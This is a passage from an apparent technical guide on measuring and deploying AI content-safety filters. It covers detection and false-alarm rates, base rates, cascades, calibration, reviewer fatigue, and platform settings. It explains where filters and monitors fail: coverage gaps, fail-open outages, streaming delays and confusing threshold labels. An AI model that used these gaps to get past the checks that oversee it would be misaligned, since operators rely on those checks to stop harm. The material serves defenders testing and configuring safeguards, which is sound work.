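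The detection rates in this study are much less certain than the flagging rates. They are all consistent with a total of only 24 harmful posts. Llama Guard 4 caught 10 of these under its own policy, or 42%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 61%. Bluesky's own moderation system caught 3 and raised no false alarms.

### Professional fields

A bank and a software company need their filters to recognize different kinds of harm. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, compared 19 filters across eight domains. They collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted rules from them, and had language models write examples that break each rule. They then had the models turn these into harmless examples on the same topics. The table shows detection rates for five of the filters, in percent:

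| Filter | Finance | Law | Education | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.0 | 74.3 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| WildGuard | 77.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| Amazon's service | 53.0 | 33.1 | 43.9 | 37.4 | 79.7 |
| Microsoft's service | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Every filter in the table did best on cybersecurity except Microsoft's service, whose standard categories don't cover most of these subjects. The others all did much worse on writing code, where the harm includes insecure or biased programs. A company with a coding assistant could easily assume that a filter with a good cybersecurity score also does well on writing code.

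The detection rates can also mislead when read without the false alarm rates. Llama Guard 4 caught 65.8% of the harmful legal items, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged roughly two thirds of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

On the social media items, the filters' average precision was 70% and their average detection rate was 48%, so Kang and colleagues conclude that filters tend to limit false alarms by letting more harm through. On Bluesky's random posts, false alarms were the more obvious problem. Part of the reason is that harmful items are more common in GuardSet-X, where they make up half of the total. The texts also differ, because language models wrote the GuardSet-X items to fit specific rules, mostly from Western institutions and global platforms. The results are a reason to test each field separately, but they don't show how well a filter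 will work with a particular bank's customers.

### Other languages

English scores are a reasonable guide to performance in other languages for some filters and a poor one for others. *Exstill* (2026) compares guard models on 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88.1% on English prompts and 85.5% on prompts in the other languages. Llama Guard 4 trailed a leading guard model by 13 to 15 points in English, but on prompts in the other five languages it scored 56.3%, 32 points below the best model. The developers of a competing filter made these measurements, and all six languages are among the best represented online.

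Results from widely used languages may not carry over to less common ones. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every model family it tested scored highest in English, where one family, gpt-oss-safeguard, reached an F1 score of 97.3%. It calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't hold in languages with less training data.

Results are less consistent in studies of the models' own refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Neither study tested separate filters, but their results are a reason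 to test each language rather than assume English is always safest.

False alarms can also vary by language. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, the developer Pierre-Yves (2025) reported that Microsoft's filter blocked a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask whether users preferred the formal or informal word for "you", labelling it as sexual content of medium severity. Pierre-Yves says such errors were much more common in French than in English, but gives no counts. An English-only test wouldn't have revealed this error, since English doesn't have separate formal and informal words for "you".

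### Long conversations

Many benchmark items are a single message, while a real conversation can contain hundreds. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guard models on harmful passages surrounded by increasing amounts of harmless text. Detection fell by more than 50% on average. When the harmless text was ordinary conversation, average detection for six of the models fell from 68.7% at about 250 tokens to 27.3% at about 32,000. When it was computer code, average detection fell from 83.7% to 49.0%.

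The researchers attribute this mainly to harmful content making up a smaller share of the text, not to length itself. This may explain why Kang and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, most filters did better on conversations than on single messages, by an average of more than 5 F1 points. Those conversations gradually revealed a harmful intent, so the additional messages gave the filter more evidence, whereas the additional text in *LongGuard* was irrelevant.

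An operator should therefore test conversations as long as its users' real ones, including some that change subject. It also needs to know how much of a conversation the filter reads at once. A filter that reads the whole conversation may miss one harmful message among many, while a filter that reads each message alone can't detect a pattern that develops over several messages. The small suicide-prevention filter in ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, for example, judges one turn at a time.

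Long test conversations written by a language model are easier to collect than real ones, but they can hide differences in how well filters work on conversations written by people. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested filters on both kinds. It used AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On machine-written conversations, both Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored close to 1. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695.

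### Testing before launch

An operator can find many of these problems before its users do. The first step is to write a policy for the product, because without one nobody can say whether a verdict is right. Category names alone are too vague. In ModerationBench, adding detailed rules to Bluesky's one-sentence definitions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. Under one of the exceptions in those rules, crude language doesn't count as rude if it expresses exasperation at a situation and doesn't attack anyone. A policy for Rota's assistant would need to say that users may repeat a myth to ask whether it's true.

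Next, the operator needs two test sets. One is a random sample of real traffic, which before launch may have to come from a pilot, a similar product or customer-service records. This sample gives a realistic false alarm rate but is a poor measure of how well the filter detects harmful requests, because 10,000 random requests to the invented chatbot would contain only about ten harmful ones.

The other collection should therefore consist of hard cases: harmful requests in the languages and styles that users are likely to choose, harmless requests that resemble them, and long conversations. For a vaccine assistant, it would include the myths the assistant is meant to correct. The operator should report results for the two collections separately, because the share of harmful requests in a combined set wouldn't match the share in the product's traffic.

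Two people should label each item without seeing each other's answers. Majumdar and colleagues first labelled a pilot of 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for borderline cases. Two of them then labelled the full set, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. On the random posts, the two labellers initially disagreed about 31 items, more than the number eventually judged harmful. When harm is this rare, a few debatable labels can noticeably change the detection rate. None of the labellers were professional moderators, and for subjects such as self-harm an operator would do better to involve a specialist.

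The operator should set aside part of the labelled material and not use it to choose a filter, write its instructions or adjust its threshold. Otherwise the final score will partly reflect how well the operator has fitted the filter to the test. The operator should keep messages from the same conversation together in one part, and do the same with near-duplicates. Once the operator has used the reserved items to make a decision, it needs new ones for the next decision.

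After that, the filter can run in **shadow mode**, in which it checks live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. For a new product, the operator can do this during a small pilot, with the model's own refusals or an existing filter still in place. Shadow mode can reveal problems that a prepared test may leave out, such as unexpected attachments or false alarms on the operator's own instructions. Reviewers should read a random sample of the flagged items and another of the rest, because the filter's misses are among the items it didn't flag. Since the new filter blocks nothing in this mode, the operator won't learn how users react to being blocked.

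Results should come with intervals. If a filter is right on a share *p* of *n* items, an approximate 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

A filter that catches 950 of 1,000 harmful items has a detection rate of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.5% to 96.2%. If it catches 19 of 20, the detection rate is the same, but the interval runs from 76% to 99%.

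Small samples are a particular problem when the operator breaks results down by group, for example by language, age or business customer. These breakdowns matter because an overall rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose that 5% of the invented chatbot's harmless requests are in Spanish, and that the filter wrongly flags 4.8% of those but only 0.8% of the others. The overall false alarm rate is still 1%, although a harmless request in Spanish is six times as likely to be flagged. A random sample of 1,000 harmless requests would include only about 50 in Spanish, with two or three false alarms among them, so the operator would need to collect extra Spanish requests to measure the difference reliably.

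## Setting the threshold and staffing the review

An operator that has measured its filter's detection and false alarm rates can estimate how many alerts the filter will raise each day and how many will be right. The invented chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches 950 of these and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. That makes 10,940 alerts, of which 950 are right, so the precision is about 8.7%.

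The same filter would look nearly perfect on a benchmark. On a test with 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, the mix in BELLS-O, it would catch 1,045 harmful prompts and raise 3 false alarms, for a precision of 99.7%. The difference is easiest to see in odds. With *p* for prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

correct alerts / false alarms = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* / *f*.

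A flag from this filter multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by *d*/*f*, which is 95. On the benchmark, the odds start at 3.7 to 1 and rise to 348 to 1. On the chatbot, they start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 10.5.

Psychologists call the neglect of these starting odds the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, corrects for it by recalculating every precision score at a prevalence of 8%, a rough estimate of the share of queries that are malicious, taken from earlier studies of real use. The invented filter's precision would be 89% at a prevalence of 8%, 49% at 1%, and below 1% at 0.01%.

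Even if the chatbot's filter caught every harmful request, its precision would rise only to 9.1%. To make half of the alerts correct, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

### Turning alerts into working hours

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, reviewing 10,940 alerts a day takes about 365 hours. That is 46 people reading for eight hours without a break, every day of the week. They would spend 23 minutes for each harmful request they found, and more if the conversations were long.

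The table compares the main ways to reduce this work. The rates for the higher threshold and the second check are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Approach | Harmful requests flagged | False alarms | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 365 |
| Raise the threshold (detection 80%, false alarms 0.1%) | 800 | 999 | 44% | 60 |
| Add a second check (catches 90% of the harmful requests it sees, clears 95% of the harmless ones) | 855 | 500 | 63% | 45 |
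| Review 500 random alerts | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 17 |
| Block without review | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0 |

**Raising the threshold** is the simplest change, but here it quadruples the misses, from 50 to 200. Filters differ in how much detection they lose at a strict threshold, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that loss. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the same classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy but lowered the detection rate at very low false alarm rates, and products often need a false alarm rate below 1%. An operator should therefore compare filters at the false alarm rate it can tolerate.

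**Reviewing a sample** lets the operator estimate the filter's precision. In a random sample of 500 alerts, reviewers would find about 43 harmful requests, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6.5% to 11.5% for the precision. But nobody would look at the other 10,440 alerts, so the operator would still have to decide what happens to them. To estimate how many harmful requests the filter missed, the operator would also need to sample the traffic that it passed, because missed requests don't generate alerts.

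**Blocking without review** is often the only practical choice in a chatbot, because users won't wait for a reviewer. A reviewer can only correct the result later, for example by lifting a restriction on an account. In the example, blocking stops 950 harmful requests but also 9,990 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if letting a harmful request through is more than 10.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true if the user can rephrase the question. It is less likely if a flag closes the user's account, so operators have more reason to pay for human review in such cases.

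### A second check on flagged requests

In a cascade, a cheap filter checks everything and a slower one checks only what the first has flagged or found doubtful. If both must agree before the system blocks a request, and their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂, false alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂.

The second check lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but the false alarm rate falls much further, so precision rises. The second check can't recover the 50 harmful requests that the first filter missed, and it misses another 95.

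The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for security testing, warns that two prompts to the same underlying model are "one detector with extra latency". If the second check in the example repeated the first filter's mistake on half of the false alarms, about 5,245 false alarms would remain instead of 500. Precision would be 14%, and review would take 203 hours a day.

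Large providers use cascades mainly to save computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's version. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, monitors every exchange. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole system refused 0.05% of production queries and added 3.5% computing overhead, compared with 150% for a single large classifier that read everything.

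On the invented chatbot, a first stage like this would escalate 55,000 requests a day, far too many for people to read but not for a model. The final refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 refusals a day. *Exstill* reports that an earlier Anthropic system raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 3,800 a day. The cascade doesn't explain the lower rate, since the single large classifier refused slightly fewer queries, 0.038%.

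Another design uses two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies those that score between the thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart raises the cost because more cases go to the language model.

This works only if the first stage has low confidence when it is wrong. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a three-stage cascade for detecting attacks on chatbots. Fixed text patterns came first, then a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, then a larger neural model. The small classifier escalated a prompt only if its score was within 0.15 of the midpoint. Only 1.9% of prompts from the same sources as the classifier's training data reached the neural model.

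On prompts from five new sources, the small classifier confidently passed 72% of the attacks, so they never reached the neural model. The neural model would have caught 97.5% of the attacks if it had checked every prompt. Widening the range of scores treated as doubtful helped, but the cascade's F1 score reached only 57%, compared with 98% for the neural model alone. An operator can check for this problem by sending the second stage a random sample of the prompts that the first stage confidently passed.

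Adding a stage can also make a cascade worse. On the familiar prompts, the small classifier had an F1 score of 96.8% by itself and 90.9% when the text patterns ran first. The patterns presumably misclassified some prompts, which then never reached the classifier.

### Several filters that can each block

Operators also stack filters so that each one checks every request and any of them can block it. A request gets through only if no filter flags it, so stacking reduces misses but adds false alarms. If the chatbot had a second filter that was as accurate as the first and made independent errors, misses would fall from 50 a day to two or three, and false alarms would nearly double, from 9,990 to 19,880.

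Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far real checks are from independent. Four language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules judged 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these actions, 560 called for a block. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of these. They both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

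Yang expresses this as a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For this pair, that gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of an independent layer. The other pairs were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and choosing models from different companies did not clearly help.

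Combining the rules with a model worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the models missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their misses were independent. One likely reason is that the rules match text patterns while the models interpret the action, so they tend to miss different cases. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between the models' misses came from cases that are hard for every model.

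Another set of rules might not help. The developers had tuned or patched these rules on two of the three collections in the test. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in the third, which covered subjects they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud computing lowered the rules' own miss rate but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. Before paying for another filter, an operator should count how many of its current misses the new one catches.

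False alarms from stacked filters can overlap too, which limits their number. But Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that seven safeguards together led to refusals of 83% of a set of harmless prompts, while no single one led to refusals of more than 39%. Some of those safeguards change the model's instructions or the prompt, so together they caused refusals that none had caused alone. The operator therefore needs to test the whole system, since testing its parts separately can understate the false alarms.

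### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

Choosing a threshold would be easier if scores were reliable probabilities. A filter is well **calibrated** if, for example, 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.2 means confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

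*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%, and even the better models had average calibration errors above 0.1. Because so many scores are close together, a small change in the threshold can change the verdict on a lot of traffic.

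*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) extended the comparison to general models. It took about 200 items, half harmful and half harmless, from each of seven public benchmarks and converted their labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Six general models and four guard models classified the items. The general models were fairly small and are now several generations old.

Their calibration errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and all six were overconfident. A well-calibrated filter can still miss many harmful items. OLMo 2, the best-calibrated of the general models that Hu ranked, missed 54% of them. Llama 3.1 had the opposite problem and flagged 85% of the harmless items.

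Overconfident scores are easy to correct with **temperature scaling**, which converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a constant and converts the result back. With a constant of 6, typical of these models, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. Hu fitted one constant per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, where it cut the calibration error to between a sixth and about a third of its original size. Scaling makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't help the filter separate harmful items from harmless ones, because the order of the scores stays the same.

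A correction fitted on a half-harmful test also fails on traffic where harm is rare. Suppose a score of 0.9 on such a test means a 90% chance that the text is harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. On the invented chatbot, only 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, so the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This calculation assumes that the harmful texts are of the same kind in both places, and that the harmless texts are too. An operator should fit the correction on its own traffic or adjust it for how common harm is there.

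Hu compared guard models with general models on six of the benchmarks, leaving out one about everyday morality because guard models aren't designed for it.

| System | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.21 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.16 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.18 |
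| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.08 |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but two missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark that covers 14 types. WildGuard and Aegis did well on both measures, though each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

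The general models' average is a poor guide to newer models, partly because Llama 3.1 raises it so much. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu included for reference, had a false alarm rate of 5.7% across all seven benchmarks, within the range of the guard models. That result fits better than the average does with BELLS-O, where the best systems of both kinds were about equally accurate.

**Sending doubtful cases to people.** Hu also simulated having people judge the items on which a model had the lowest confidence. When people took half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma 2, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2, which often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Half of the invented chatbot's traffic would be 500,000 requests a day, which is too many for people to review, so its operator could use this method only to choose among alerts or among requests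 within a narrow band of scores.

### The safety margin

Calibrated probabilities let an operator derive the threshold from the cost of each error. Suppose a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking a request that has a probability *q* of being harmful has an expected cost of 1 − *q*, and passing it has an expected cost of λ*q*. Blocking is therefore better when

*q* > 1 / (1 + λ).

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the operator should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though most requests near that threshold are harmless. A threshold that deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless creates a **safety margin**.

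Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues for a wide margin, which means blocking even requests that look only slightly suspicious. Because classifiers make mistakes, this catches some harmful requests that would otherwise get through. It also gives some protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only material that was probably harmless anyway. A company can also release a model sooner with a wide margin and narrow it later, as Anthropic did for biology.

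The argument against a strict threshold is that it mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after its launch and getting a less capable model. The question worked normally a day later. Anthropic concedes that a classifier it added in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its filters.

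The right margin depends on figures that are hard to get. The operator has to judge how much harm a miss would do, and for something like a biological weapon the harm could be so large that the formula would justify blocking almost any related question. The operator also needs to know how many more harmful requests a wider margin catches. Anthropic's announcement illustrates the margin with a diagram but doesn't include that count, so outsiders can't tell whether a narrower margin would have been nearly as safe. A wide margin is easier to defend when another model answers the blocked requests, but harder when people review every alert, since each extra false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

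### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

The 365-hour figure depends on reviewers judging the last alert of the day as well as they judge the first. **Alarm fatigue** is the tendency of people who get many false alarms to respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all. The term is best known from hospitals, where patient monitors sound often, usually without need. Similarly, research on visual search, including baggage screening, has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

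It is uncertain how well these findings apply to people who read chatbot conversations, because they can reread a text, while a nurse hears an alarm in the middle of other work. The studies of filters don't resolve this uncertainty. Hu's simulation had no reviewers and left the doubtful items out of the error rate, and Yang had no data on human review.

Yang's results show how much can depend on the reviewers. One of the models often answered "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those answers count as catches, but 9.8% if they don't. An operator with no reviewers would have a miss rate close to 9.8% if its system let the actions marked "review" go ahead.

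If reviewers at the invented chatbot recognize 80% of the harmful requests among the alerts, they confirm 760 of the 950, so the filter and reviewers together detect 76% of harmful requests instead of 95%. If the reviewers also wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, about 500 harmless requests a day still count as harmful after review.

An operator can measure reviewers' detection rate by adding alerts with known answers to the queue without telling reviewers which they are. These test items should include subtle cases and be about as rare as real harm is among the alerts, or reviewers may become more attentive than usual. Judging one reviewer takes a fair number of harmful test items. For example, a reviewer who catches 40 of 50 has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%.

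## Connecting the filter: coverage, outages and settings

The invented chatbot's filter stops 950 of 1,000 harmful requests a day only because every request reaches it and it always answers. In a real product, some traffic may take another route, and the filter may sometimes be down. **Coverage** is the share of traffic that passes through the filter at all. Availability is the share of that traffic for which the filter returns a usable verdict. Together with the detection rate, they give

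effective detection = coverage × availability × detection rate.

With a coverage of 90%, an availability of 99.5% and a detection rate of 95%, effective detection is 0.90 × 0.995 × 0.95 = 0.85. The chatbot would then let through about 149 harmful requests a day instead of 50. About 100 of them never reach the filter, 4 or 5 arrive while it is down, and it misses the other 45. Raising the detection rate to 99% would stop 36 more a day, while connecting the existing filter to all traffic would stop about 95 more.

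The formula assumes that harmful requests are as likely as others to reach the filter and get a verdict, and that the product lets requests through when the filter is down. The first assumption often fails. If the tenth of traffic that the filter doesn't cover consisted of file uploads and contained 30% of the harmful requests, effective detection would be 0.70 × 0.995 × 0.95, or 66%. The formula also leaves out the model's own refusals, which stop some of the requests that don't reach the filter.

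A coverage gap is hard to notice from the alerts. In the example, the number of alerts would fall from 10,940 a day to about 9,800, and their precision would stay at 8.7%.

### Traffic that misses the filter

An operator can look for gaps by comparing the number of requests its models answered with the number of verdicts its filter recorded. It should do this separately for each route into the product, such as the website, the phone app and file uploads.

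Many gaps in filter coverage come from default settings. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway, software that sits between a product and the AI services it uses. By default, the gateway sends only the user's input to Amazon's filter, so the filter doesn't check the model's answers until the operator changes a setting.

Other gaps depend on how the operator connects the filter. Google sells access to its Gemini models through Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and offers a filter called Model Armor. The filter can screen PDFs, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the built-in connection doesn't support documents, so the operator has to send them to the filter separately. A company could test Model Armor on documents, get good results, and then connect it in a way that leaves documents unscreened.

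Microsoft's filter doesn't apply to audio models, and Microsoft says some other model types on its platform have no content filtering either. Its guardrails (named sets of filter settings) work for agents built with its own agent service but not for other agents that customers register on the platform.

Agents need more checks than chatbots because text also travels between the model and its tools. On Microsoft's platform, the filter scans these exchanges only if the operator adds controls for them. Otherwise, an agent could read a harmful web page that the filter hadn't checked, although the filter would still check the agent's final answer. Microsoft also has a detector for prompt injection in documents, which its *Configure content filters* lists as off by default. To use it, the operator must turn it on and write code that marks which parts of a prompt are documents.

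A filter may also cover only part of a conversation. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the filter checks each prompt and answer separately, without the conversation history. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a page from 2024, describes checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on the user's latest message. Mistakes in the operator's code can make this worse. OpenAI warns developers not to save a user's message to the conversation history before checking it, because a blocked message would then stay in the history and the product would send it to the model again on every later turn.

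### Settings that override other settings

Even when the filter covers all the traffic, it may not use the settings the operator expects. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, the model has a High threshold for violence, while the agent has a Low one and no violence controls for its tools. The filter therefore checks the user's questions and the final answers at Low, and it doesn't check tool calls or tool responses for violence.

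An agent inherits the model's guardrail only if it has none of its own, so adding one can remove existing protection. For example, if a company sets a strict self-harm threshold for its model and then gives the agent a new guardrail to detect personal data, the strict threshold no longer applies to the agent unless the company sets it again. Some of Microsoft's preview controls also have no effect on agents, even though an operator can include them in a guardrail assigned to an agent.

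These rules have changed recently. In September 2025, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum told a customer that filters could be attached only to models, not to agents (Parashar, 2025). An operator who still relied on that answer would check the model's settings and could miss those the agent uses.

Individual requests can also have their own settings. Microsoft lets the operator's code name a different filter configuration in a single request, which overrides the usual one. Google lets a request name a Model Armor template, but then the platform's own safety filters don't run. If the operator instead sets up Model Armor for the whole project, both can run, and the stricter verdict applies.

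Google's command for connecting Model Armor to a whole project starts it in "inspect only" mode, a form of shadow mode. Google recommends starting this way to see how much the filter would block. However, the filter's verdicts go to a logging service that the operator has to turn on. If the operator only runs the command, the filter neither blocks harmful requests nor leaves a useful record of them.

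### Which setting is strictest

Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels its strictest threshold, Low, "least restrictive". Its older documentation describes filtering content of low, medium and high severity as the "strictest" configuration, both on the 2024 page and in a December 2025 version of *Configure content filters*. All three describe the same filter behavior, so the newer labels are probably a mistake. A separate Microsoft page about severity levels repeats them.

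Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for blocked legitimate content lists an overly restrictive setting, such as "High blocking", as a possible cause. An operator who responded by switching from High to Low would get more false alarms.

The confusion may arise because "high" can describe either the severity of the content or the strength of the blocking. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, a guide outside Microsoft's own documentation, uses "lowest blocking" for the setting that stops only high-severity content.

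Google's settings are also named High, Medium and Low, but they refer to the filter's confidence that the content breaks a rule, while Microsoft's refer to severity. Google's "Low and above" flags the most content, as Low does at Microsoft, but the two scales aren't interchangeable. A mild but unmistakable insult would score low on severity and high on confidence, so Microsoft's High setting would probably allow it and Google's would probably flag it.

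An operator can send a mild, a moderate and a severe test item through the filter at each setting rather than rely on labels. The operator should test text and images separately. Microsoft's default threshold is medium for text models but low, which is stricter, for image models.

### When the filter is down

When a filter doesn't return a result, a product can **fail open**, letting the traffic through, or **fail closed**, blocking it. Microsoft's filter fails open. If it is down or takes too long, the request completes without filtering and returns status 200, the standard web code for success. In Microsoft's example, the response also reports that the answer ended normally. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft tells customers to check for this object, but software that checks only for blocks will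 treat the unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter.

Checks for the error can also fail because the name of its field varies. Microsoft's current documentation calls the field `content_filter_results`, while the 2024 page calls it `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, forum user henry_coding101 (2025) posted a response that contained both fields, with the error in the singular one and nothing in the plural one. A check of the plural field alone would have missed the error. The user was trying to block a Cantonese term for a form of self-harm. The word list worked on questions, but the filter didn't run on the answer, and nobody in the thread established why.

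Looking for evidence that the filter ran is safer than looking for evidence that it failed. The operator's code can require a verdict for every category it expects and treat anything else as unchecked. This works only if clean responses include verdicts. Microsoft's documentation also shows clean responses with no filtering details, so the operator needs a version of the interface that always returns verdicts.

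Google's built-in connection skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. If the filter is set to block, though, the connection reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota. A request that names a template missing from the region fails. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of AI testing tools, warns that a successful answer without a block signal doesn't prove that the filter ran. It recommends counting skipped checks separately from checks that found nothing.

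OpenAI's Guardrails library, which developers use to add checks to calls to its models, also fails open by default. If a check can't run, the library continues and reports that the check found no violation. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", a name that could suggest the opposite. One cause OpenAI mentions is an invalid model name, so a typing error could disable a check until someone noticed. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error.

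LiteLLM, a gateway that can connect a product to Google's Model Armor filter, can block requests when the filter returns an error. During an outage, it can therefore block requests that Google's own connection would let through. By default, LiteLLM also blocks attachments that it can't scan. TrueFoundry, another gateway, lets the operator choose whether to enforce a filter's verdicts, enforce them but ignore errors, or only record them.

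### Choosing what happens during an outage

Suppose the invented chatbot's filter covers all traffic and is available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. If the chatbot fails open, about 5 harmful requests a day go through unchecked. If it fails closed, it stops those 5 but also blocks 4,995 harmless requests, half as many as the filter's normal false alarms.

Failing closed is therefore worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through is more than 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. For the filter's ordinary alerts, the threshold was 10.5 times. The threshold is higher during an outage because the operator has no flags to go by, and an average request is much less likely to be harmful than a flagged one.

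Failing open is easiest to defend when the possible harm is mild and people need the service. A hospital probably shouldn't lose its staff assistant because a profanity filter is down. The model's own refusals also still give some protection. Failing closed makes more sense when a single miss could do serious or permanent damage, as with an agent that can transfer money. It is also safer when people may misuse the product deliberately, because they could take advantage of an outage and push harmful requests above the average of 5 a day.

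When a filter fails, operators can often find a compromise between blocking everything and letting everything through. The product could retry the check for a second or two, switch to a small backup filter, or keep ordinary chat running while turning off uploads and tools. It could also block requests about weapons but allow swearing, provided something simpler than the broken filter can tell them apart.

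### Answers that appear as the model writes them

When an answer is streamed, a working filter can still act too late. By default, Microsoft holds back each section of a streamed answer until the filter has checked it, so the user sees the answer in chunks. The 2024 page also describes an asynchronous option for approved customers, which shows text immediately and checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 English words, enough for a complete set of short instructions.

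AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same two options on Amazon Bedrock. The asynchronous option can't mask sensitive information, such as a customer's account number, so an operator who switches to it for speed may lose this privacy protection.

With asynchronous checks, harmful text may already be on the screen when the filter flags it, so the operator's software has to remove or cover that text as well as stop the answer. Microsoft's messages give the position up to which the filter has checked the text, so the software can identify the part that is still unchecked. The user may still have read or copied the harmful text before it disappears.

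When a filter checks an answer in sections before the user sees them, smaller sections let it stop the answer sooner. But they require more calls to the filter and give it less context each time, unless it also sees the earlier text. Kong gives the example of collecting 50 tokens before each check. A 600-token answer would then need 12 checks, compared with 3 for 200-token sections.

Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, describes another way to save time, in which its product runs the check at the same time as the model but holds the answer until the check finishes. This adds a delay only when the check takes longer than the model. Promptfoo says Google's built-in connection to Model Armor doesn't support streaming, so an operator that streams its answers would need to connect the filter another way.

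### Replies without a verdict

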